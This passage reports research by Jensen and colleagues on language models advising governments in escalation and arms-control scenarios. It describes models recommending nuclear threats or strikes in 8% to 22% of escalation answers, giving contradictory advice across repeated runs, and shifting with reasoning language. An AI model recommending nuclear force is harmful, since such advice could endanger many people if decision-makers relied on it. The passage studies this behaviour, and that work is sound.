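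The models in the larger study still recommended threatening nuclear force in 8% to 22% of their answers about escalation. Their advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions about escalation. In 24% of cases, its five answers included both a nuclear threat or attack and a non-nuclear option. Two governments that consulted the same model about the same crisis could therefore get opposite advice.

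An AI model's advice can depend even on the language it reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two imaginary countries compete for a resource called "oranium" and only one has nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The resource was equally scarce in both languages, so scarcity can't explain the difference.

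The most encouraging result came from a small follow-up by Jensen and colleagues. Their original arms-control questions had offered only a choice between cooperating and refusing. The follow-up repeated some questions and let the models reject all the listed options. In 14 of 24 answers, the models rejected both and proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. A government that accepted such an offer would still need a way to check whether the other side was meeting those conditions.
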